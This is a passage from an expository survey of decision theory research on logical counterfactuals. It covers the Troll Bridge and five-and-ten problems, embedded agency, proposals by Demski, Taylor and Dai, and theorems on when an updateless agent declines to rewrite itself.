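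Demski compares the agent to an EDT agent in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion makes people more likely to smoke and to get cancer. The EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. In the bridge problem, inconsistency takes the place of the lesion, since it would make the agent cross and also make the troll blow up the bridge. Both agents treat an action they are considering as if they had observed themselves taking it.

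Some commenters thought the agent was right. One explained that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it has proved that it is consistent, so it is inconsistent, so it had better not cross. Demski replied with the example of a chess player who sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by exposing her queen. She doesn't make the move because she thinks that only poor players expose their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate. He later conceded that a move can be real evidence that you are playing badly today. It still seems circular to avoid a move because you would play badly afterwards if the only sign of that is making the move.

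### Why weighing the risk does not help

A probabilistic agent ought to do better, because it could accept a small risk that its logic is unsound. Demski gives the agent a probability distribution that assigns zero to anything PA can refute. The agent crosses if the probability of crossing is zero and stays if the probability of staying is zero. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if the expected utilities are equal. If the agent crosses because it gave crossing probability zero, the troll blows up the bridge.

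Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses. The agent believes whatever is provable, and staying is worth 0, so higher expected utility can't be its reason for crossing. It must have used the zero-probability rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, it really is provable that crossing yields −10, and the agent stays.

This is much harder to defend. The argument works just as well if the explosion has a payoff of -0.000001 and a safe crossing is still worth 10. The agent gives a safe crossing no chance, so it isn't being cautious.

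Exploration doesn't help either, because the troll can count a random crossing as a dumb one. In the version in *Musings on Exploration*, staying is worth 0.5, crossing safely is worth 1, and the troll destroys the bridge exactly when the agent is exploring. Every exploratory crossing then yields 0, although a deliberate one would have been safe. Demski also reports that an exploring logical inductor agent might cross successfully for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then find the Löbian proof and stop. He left out the proof for this case.

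An agent that learns only from rewards and doesn't reason logically can also fail if the troll punishes exploration. But if it starts out optimistic enough about crossing, it crosses deliberately, finds that the bridge holds, and keeps crossing. Demski's argument applies to agents that do reason logically, whatever their initial beliefs.

### What each escape gives up

The simplest proposal is to have the agent cross by default when it has no reason to prefer either action. The original argument then fails, because it assumes that the agent stays when in doubt. Demski replied that the troll could treat crossing by default as another dumb reason. In any case, he didn't think the soundness of an agent's reasoning should depend on its default.

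Dropping the chicken rule would mean no longer assuming that the agent can never rule out its own actions. The troll could then no longer exploit the rule, but spurious proofs would return, and Demski considered those much more common.

Others wanted to drop the assumption that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. They argued that an agent 99 percent confident in its own logic could just cross. Demski answered that the proof is short, and that an agent loses its confidence that crossing is safe once it finds the proof. A commenter objected that Löb's theorem might not apply to an agent that can find only finitely many proofs. Demski pointed to the version of the theorem for bounded proof searches, though he acknowledged that it needs further assumptions.

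The agent could instead stop thinking before it found the proof. This gives up the assumption that the agent acts on the best conclusions it can reach, and the agent needs a way to decide when to stop. If it stops very early, its beliefs may be unreliable, but if it waits for them to improve, it may find the proof first. The commenter who suggested this also proposed letting the agent restore an earlier state of its beliefs, which gives up the assumption that it keeps what it has learned. Demski imagined a predictor who punishes every action except one, but only if the agent has realized this is happening. An agent that realized it and then restored its earlier beliefs would forget which action was safe and still be punished.

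*Counterfactual Induction* still based counterfactuals on proof length, but did so within a variant of logical induction. The method gives definite answers about impossible worlds, but the agent's beliefs are no longer an ordinary probability distribution. Demski's own later proposal, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), drops the assumption that an agent must expect whatever its action provably implies.

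One could also accept that the agent shouldn't cross, which means giving up the intuition that it could have crossed safely. Demski allowed that Troll Bridge might be too hard, and that agents might have to remain vulnerable to this kind of reasoning.

### Counterfactuals from outside and from inside

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the agent was using counterfactuals that are right only for an outside observer. An observer who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but the agent shouldn't reason that way while it is still deciding.

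*Embedded Agency* contrasts these two points of view more generally. Demski and Garrabrant begin with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He is outside the game and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and look for the best input. Emmy, by contrast, is part of the world she is trying to improve. That world may contain copies of her, and her choice is itself a fact about it. She will take only one action, so it isn't clear what it means for that action to be better than the others.

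Like Alexei, we usually stand outside the decision problems we discuss. It seems obvious that an agent in the five-and-ten problem would get $10 by taking the $10, because in stating the problem we have already separated the agent from the rest of the world. We can then substitute different programs for the agent and compare the results. Demski and Garrabrant think most of the difficulty lies in making that separation.

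Emmy can't do this from inside her environment, because she can't observe how the payoff would vary with her action. Without exploring, she isn't guaranteed to learn realistic counterfactuals. Exploring teaches her what happens when she acts unpredictably, which may differ from what would happen if she acted that way as a rule. Uncertainty about her situation doesn't help much either. If she is 95 percent sure that she faces the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still work in the cases where she does.

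Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals and agents just invent them, but they don't think this removes the puzzle, because people manage to take the $10. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might have a strange idea about taking the $5 instead, such as that she would have to be blind to do it. This does no harm, because the $5 still looks worse. But a formal agent can take the $5, know that it takes the $5, and make equally absurd predictions about what would happen if it took the $10.

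## Attempts to define or avoid logical counterfactuals (2019–2026)

Demski and Garrabrant suspected that agents might invent their counterfactuals, but even then, some inventions could be better than others. From 2019, Demski looked for rules to distinguish the better ones. Other writers tried to define logical counterfactuals outright, or to show that agents can manage without them. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives a reason to expect that doing without them will be hard. An optimal decision function has to compare acts it will not perform, so it must handle counterfactuals somehow.

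### Forgetting that you are in town

*Operationalizing FDT* defines a version of Pearl's surgery for logical graphs and tests it on Parfit's hitchhiker. Rescue is worth 1,000 to the hitchhiker, and paying the driver costs her 1. The graph has a node for "does my algorithm pay?", with arrows to the rescue and to the payment. Setting the node to "yes" yields 999 and "no" yields 0, so she should pay.

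But she makes the decision in town, after the rescue. In an ordinary causal graph, everything downstream of an act lies in the future, so the agent can't have observed it. In a logical graph she can. If she sets the node to "no" and still remembers that she is in town, she concludes that she would keep both her life and her money. The surgery therefore has to make her forget whatever she has observed downstream of the node. She can also either cut the links into the node, as Pearl does, or leave them in place, which gives four possible operations:

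| | Remember downstream observations | Forget them |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the links into the decision | Refuses to pay | Pays |
| Leave them in place | Refuses to pay (this is EDT) | Pays |

The two operations that lead her to pay disagree about another case, logical XOR blackmail. You have found a proof that you will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money doesn't affect whether you die. If you leave the links in place, you burn the money because doing so implies that you won't die soon, whereas if you cut them, you keep it. The post's author is unsure which operation is better, and also doubts that anyone could come to know such a thing if the two events were unconnected.

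Forgetting also seems to handle Drescher's digit of pi. The full box his agent saw is downstream of her choice, so she would forget it and could no longer infer the digit. If the predictor tells her that a simulation of the universe ended with a full box, that fact is also downstream of her choice.

All this assumes a graph. The author proposes to derive the graph from conditional independence, the property Yudkowsky used in his calculator example. You guess which logical facts influence which, check whether your probabilities show the independence the guess implies, and revise the guess until they do. The check is useless for facts you already know, since their probabilities are close to 0 or 1. For those, you would have to return to an earlier state of belief, perhaps an earlier day's prices in a logical inductor. Alternatively, you could count two facts as dependent if their shortest proofs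 share some structure, which you can do even when you know both facts.

Sharing structure is a symmetrical relation, however, so it doesn't determine which way an arrow points. Patterns of independence among many facts can settle some of the directions, but several graphs may fit the same pattern. The author expects real cases to be rich enough to settle the rest. That may be so, but a correlation between a decision and a prediction is, by itself, consistent with an arrow in either direction, and the direction was in dispute when the agent could simulate its predictor.

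The definition also causes a problem in a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. On one common view, when she wakes she should consider tails twice as likely as heads, because tails produces twice as many awakenings. If she also treats her decision to bet as settling what she does at both awakenings, she counts the second awakening twice and accepts bets on tails at odds of 4 to 1, which lose money. FDT has the same problem because it treats an agent's decision as settling what her copies do. The author proposes never updating on observations, while still updating on logical arguments. This requires a boundary between doing a sum in your head and reading the answer off a calculator, and the author calls that boundary "arbitrary and ugly".

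The author persists because CDT's counterfactuals seem worse than FDT's. Suppose someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances and offers her a button each time. She gets $1,000 if at least two copies press it and loses $1 if exactly one does. The copies can't differ, so nobody can lose the dollar. But a follower of CDT who expects the other copies not to press thinks pressing would make her the only one, so she doesn't press. The author admits that FDT also involves imagining impossible situations, but the one CDT imagines here, in which only one copy presses, seems "totally unreasonable".

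### Counterfactuals as opinions

Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* develops Eisenstat's idea that counterfactuals may be subjective in the way probabilities are. Probability theory requires a person's probabilities for a claim and its negation to add up to 1, but mostly leaves it to them how probable the claim is. Similarly, agents might be free to hold almost any opinions about untaken actions as long as they obey a few rules. One rule is that if an agent believes one-boxing would get it $10, and it one-boxes, it must get $10 or give up the belief.

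A theory with only this rule permits two-boxing. Demski rejected it because he thought a bookmaker could exploit any agent whose counterfactual expectation for an act differs from its conditional expectation. Newcomb's problem shows how this might work. Let the small box hold $1 and the large box $10 or nothing, with a perfect predictor. A causal reasoner hasn't made up her mind and thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. Conditional on taking both, she is certain that the large box is empty. But she regards its contents as independent of her act, so she also thinks that if she took both, it would have a 50 percent chance of being full. The bookmaker makes three offers:

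1. Before she decides, he pays her $1 for a ticket that obliges her to pay $10 if the large box is full. The sale is void unless she takes both boxes, so she expects never to pay.
2. He offers a bet on her choice, in which she wins $2 if she takes both boxes and loses $1 if she takes one.
3. While she is deciding, he offers to sell the ticket back for $4 if she takes both boxes. She now values it at $5, so she agrees.

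If she takes both boxes, she loses $3 on the ticket and wins $2 on the bet, for a net loss of $1. If she takes one box, she also loses $1, all of it on the bet.

She could avoid this by foreseeing the third offer and refusing the first. Demski himself had noticed a different weakness in 2019. The argument shows that a causal reasoner's choices are inconsistent over time, but so are those of an EDT agent, for instance in counterfactual mugging. If this inconsistency is a reason to abandon CDT, it seems to favour UDT over EDT.

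If conditional and counterfactual expectations have to match, EDT gives the right counterfactuals, but it also keeps agents from crossing the Troll Bridge. Demski's solution is to calculate the two expectations differently but have them match in reality. Suppose an agent's expectations for crossing are both 10. The argument against crossing begins by supposing that crossing provably yields −10. Under that supposition, the agent's conditional expectation falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. The agent acts on the counterfactual expectation, so it crosses for a good reason, the troll leaves the bridge alone, and the argument fails. The troll could decide to punish any agent whose two expectations differ. But that would punish every agent that departs from EDT, and agents that follow EDT don't cross anyway, so no agent could succeed.

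It remains to find rules that bring the two expectations together. Experience alone may not do it, as Demski shows with repeated rounds of the same Newcomb game. Let p be the probability that the agent one-boxes. A logical inductor might contain traders who support each of these hypotheses:

| | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal hypothesis | 10p | 1 + 10p |
| Logical hypothesis | 10 | 1 |

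When the agent is sure what it will do, the hypotheses give the same value for that act. When it is unsure, the logical hypothesis correctly predicts the value of whichever act the agent takes, but traders who back that hypothesis may still not profit. Suppose the agent one-boxes and gets $10. If the causal hypothesis dominates the market, the agent now believes that two-boxing would have brought $11, and it will never observe otherwise. Traders who bet that two-boxing would have brought $1 have probably lost their money for good.

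Refunding bets on untaken actions would protect those traders. Ordinary conditional bets already do this, but a logical inductor's conditional probabilities also respond to proofs, which brings back the Troll Bridge problem. Demski wanted a conditional bet that such proofs would not affect. This would require giving up the definition of P(o | a) as P(o and a) divided by P(a), even when P(a) is above zero. He hadn't constructed such a bet, and the proposal didn't cover counterfactual mugging.

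### Not knowing which copy you are

Demski had earlier defended the view that CDT and EDT agree once a decision problem is described carefully enough. His argument, which is related to the tickle defence, was that if an agent's act depends only on her beliefs, and she knows what those beliefs are, then nothing else can make the act correlate with the outcome without her knowledge. In January 2019, in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he concluded that much of the argument depended on drawing every problem as a kind of graph in which an agent can't doubt what she has observed.

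He now preferred a framework of Taylor's in which an agent has no memory and may make the same observation at several points, including inside a predictor's simulation. In his version of the transparent Newcomb problem, the small box holds $100 and the large one holds either $1,000 or nothing. Omega first simulates the agent in front of two full boxes, and the real large box is full only if the simulated agent leaves the small box behind.

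An agent who sees two full boxes can now reason causally and still one-box. Suppose that she normally one-boxes, cares only about the real money, and thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated. If she is real, taking both boxes gains her $100. If she is simulated, taking both makes Omega leave the real large box empty, so her real self gets $100 instead of $1,000. On average, taking both boxes costs her $400. Her act in the simulation physically causes what Omega does next, so she doesn't have to imagine her algorithm returning two different things.

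The post claimed that causal reasoning with this kind of self-doubt was equivalent to Dai's original UDT. Dai gave a counterexample in which a driver passes two junctions she can't tell apart. Leaving the road at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2, so she should keep going. But if her policy is to leave, she can be sure that she is at the first junction. Using causal reasoning, she concludes that if she kept going, she would leave at the second and get 0, so she leaves. Using UDT, she compares the policies and keeps going. Demski accepted the correction and later added a note that he no longer endorsed the post's direction.

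The approach also needs a description of every place where the agent's policy operates. This is straightforward when a predictor simulates the agent, but a predictor who proves a theorem about her code doesn't obviously contain a copy of her that she could mistake herself for.

A more hopeful idea in the post is that an agent could get counterfactuals by running its own code on observations it hasn't made. It might find that it would take both boxes if it saw them full, and notice that it never sees them full. It would then have real data about what follows from a choice it never makes. Demski couldn't turn this into a working method.

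### Different code, or an unknown program

In *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020), Taylor argued that trying to define logical counterfactuals was a mistake, because anyone who reasons long enough about an incoherent world will reach a contradiction. Taylor's example is a robot that learns its source code, A, and then takes action X. Later it runs A and finds that A returns X. If the robot still believes it could have taken action Y, it seems to need a world where A returns Y.

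Taylor's first alternative is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. On this view, the robot was unsure what it would do and chose by working out what each action implied, as proof-based agents do. But once someone knows that the robot takes X, every implication that begins "if it takes Y" is true, so a later observer can't use these implications to judge whether the robot chose well. The program that always returns Low raised the same difficulty. Spurious proofs also remain a danger.

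In the second alternative, the robot's code depends on its whole policy. A robot that would take Y on seeing code A can't have code A, so it would have seen some other code, B. No contradiction arises, and a spurious proof about what A returns doesn't apply to a robot running B. Schwarz's supposition is similar, in that the agent imagines being a different kind of agent. The drawback is that what the robot sees now depends on what it would do afterwards.

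Demski asked in the comments whether this just moved the contradiction further back, to a conflict between the new code and the way the programmers wrote it. Taylor answered that the programmers would also have acted differently, for some earlier reason, and so on back to different random events or even different laws of physics.

That made Demski doubt that such worlds could guide a decision. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left pays 10 and going right pays 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine a world where its code makes it go right despite this experience. Such a world might be strange in other ways, and going right might pay 100 there. The agent could then keep going right in the real world because an agent in a luckier world would. Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals require something even stranger, a program that maximizes its payoff and returns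 the worse action. It seems easier to imagine not being a maximizer. Demski came to find the idea more plausible but still expected it to fail in this way. Taylor later thought it worked less well than the post had suggested.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the agent also considers which program it might be running, but does so through ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Agents treat the whole universe, themselves included, as an unknown program, and consider simpler programs more probable. When an agent considers an action, it updates on taking it, which shifts its beliefs towards universes where its policy takes that action.

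In the twin dilemma, a universe where both players run the same program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs, so the agent gives it more weight. Updating on "I cooperate" then makes it more likely that the twin cooperates, without anyone having to specify a dependence between the two players. The theory measures how similar two agents are by how well their programs compress together, which is a candidate for the measure of similarity that Levinstein and Soares lacked.

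However, the agent has to be unsure of its own policy. If it had worked out what its code returns, it would again be conditioning on an event with probability zero. It also updates on its history, so it would presumably refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. The universes it considers must include the true one, which contains the agent itself, so the paper starts from a very wide class that includes every computable universe.

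### Loyalty to a past self

*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* tries to keep LDT's advice while giving up the claim that following it is rational at the moment of choice. The post begins with a blackmailer who threatens only people he expects to pay. Everyone agrees that you should commit beforehand to refusing if you can. The post suggests going further and making a "great commitment" now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

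Someone who has made the commitment pays Parfit's driver, although she would rather keep the money. In a variant of MacAskill's bomb case, taking the safe box would mean a few hours of cleaning, and she takes the box with the bomb. On this account, she doesn't think she can change the prediction and may wish she had never made the commitment, but she feels bound by it. It is easier to believe that a person would feel this way than that burning to death is her best option. The account also resembles MacAskill's proposal to evaluate acts and characters separately.

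A commitment can't influence a prediction already made, which is why a CDT agent couldn't repair itself in time to escape retro blackmail. The post answers that nobody has been predicting people's earlier selves accurately enough for this to matter. That seems true of humans, but it doesn't help an artificial agent if a blackmailer has its original code. The post also concedes that you still need counterfactuals to know which commitments would have been good, for instance when the other party is similar to you but not identical. Its author doesn't ultimately prefer the commitment reading.

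### More puzzles than before

In September 2023, Dai published a short assessment, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Dai thought MIRI had perhaps been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance, and that academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had presented UDT as a source of new problems. Dai added that this criticism was probably unfair, because Dai had not objected to MIRI's drafts. Dai was also no longer sure that UDT was on the right track.

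Logical counterfactuals are one of seven problems on Dai's list. Another is that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code, so it is unclear how humans should reason about whether their decisions correlate with other people's. A third concerns a population where most people follow TDT or UDT, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell which theory anyone else follows. They pair up at random for a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs of the twin dilemma, the majority cooperate and mostly get 2, while the CDT minority defect and mostly get 3. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued for FDT by pointing to how well its followers do, but in this case the followers of CDT do better.

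One commenter thought this showed only that you benefit when others wrongly believe that your choice depends on theirs. A second commenter, who worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that can't describe their environment completely, argued that no decision theory could do better than every rival. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Any sensible player swerves if the opponent is a rock, which never swerves. Two players who both follow the ideal theory must do equally well against each other, perhaps by tossing a coin to decide who swerves, so the rock does better than the ideal theory. Dai answered that a rock has no decision theory, whereas a CDT agent in this population seems to have a good reason not to adopt UDT.

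Dai has since called UDT a relatively promising direction to explore rather than a good decision theory. In practice Dai relies mostly on standard game theory and common-sense ethics, guessing that humans' decisions have so little logical correlation that people would make much the same choices under LDT as under CDT. A commenter on *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* distinguished between a probably accurate description of what the right theory must contain and a theory that someone could run.

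### When an updateless agent leaves itself alone

LDT's supporters had long claimed that an agent following the right theory would not want to replace it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) gave what they believed were the first published proofs of this for UDT. They write each option as "my policy responds to this observation with a", which makes sense as long as the agent hasn't worked out its own policy. Their theorems therefore concern an agent that does not yet know what it will choose.

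An agent using UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if a policy's expected utility depends only on how the agent outwardly behaves. The proof is short. For any policy that involves rewriting itself, there is an equally good one in which the agent only pretends to, and then acts as the rewritten version would have acted. The assumption excludes cases like Dai's submitted program, where other players respond to the agent's code. Demski and colleagues also found the result unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision.

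Dai's original UDT chooses one response at a time, so it can get stuck with a worse combination of responses than it would get by choosing them together. This sometimes gives it a reason to rewrite itself as UDT1.1. To prove that the agent won't rewrite itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that it never gets stuck in this way. They admit that this comes close to assuming the conclusion.

Their third theorem does not need that assumption. The agent knows that its later choices will follow its decision rule, but not what they will be. Each act of self-modification can change only one response, and the agent must expect its separate choices to fit together. It must also estimate the value of a future choice as accurately as if it knew the choice. Demski and colleagues consider this last requirement a weakness and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know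 the move.

The proofs also take the agent's starting beliefs as given. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent that did whatever its earliest self would have wanted could behave almost arbitrarily. Demski and colleagues illustrate the behavior they want instead with a version of counterfactual mugging. Omega asks for $10 if a coin lands heads, and pays $100 on tails to anyone who would have paid on heads. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega first lets the agent watch some practice tosses.

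If Omega bases its payment on what the agent would do after those particular tosses, a UDT1.1 agent uses them to estimate the coin's bias, and pays if the estimated chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent ignores the ones it saw and pays as though the coin were fair. So an updateless agent learns from evidence whenever the predictor takes that evidence into account. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations in the same way, so that a bad starting point would do less harm. They don't yet know how to do this, partly because it isn't clear what should count as an observation when an agent learns something just by thinking.
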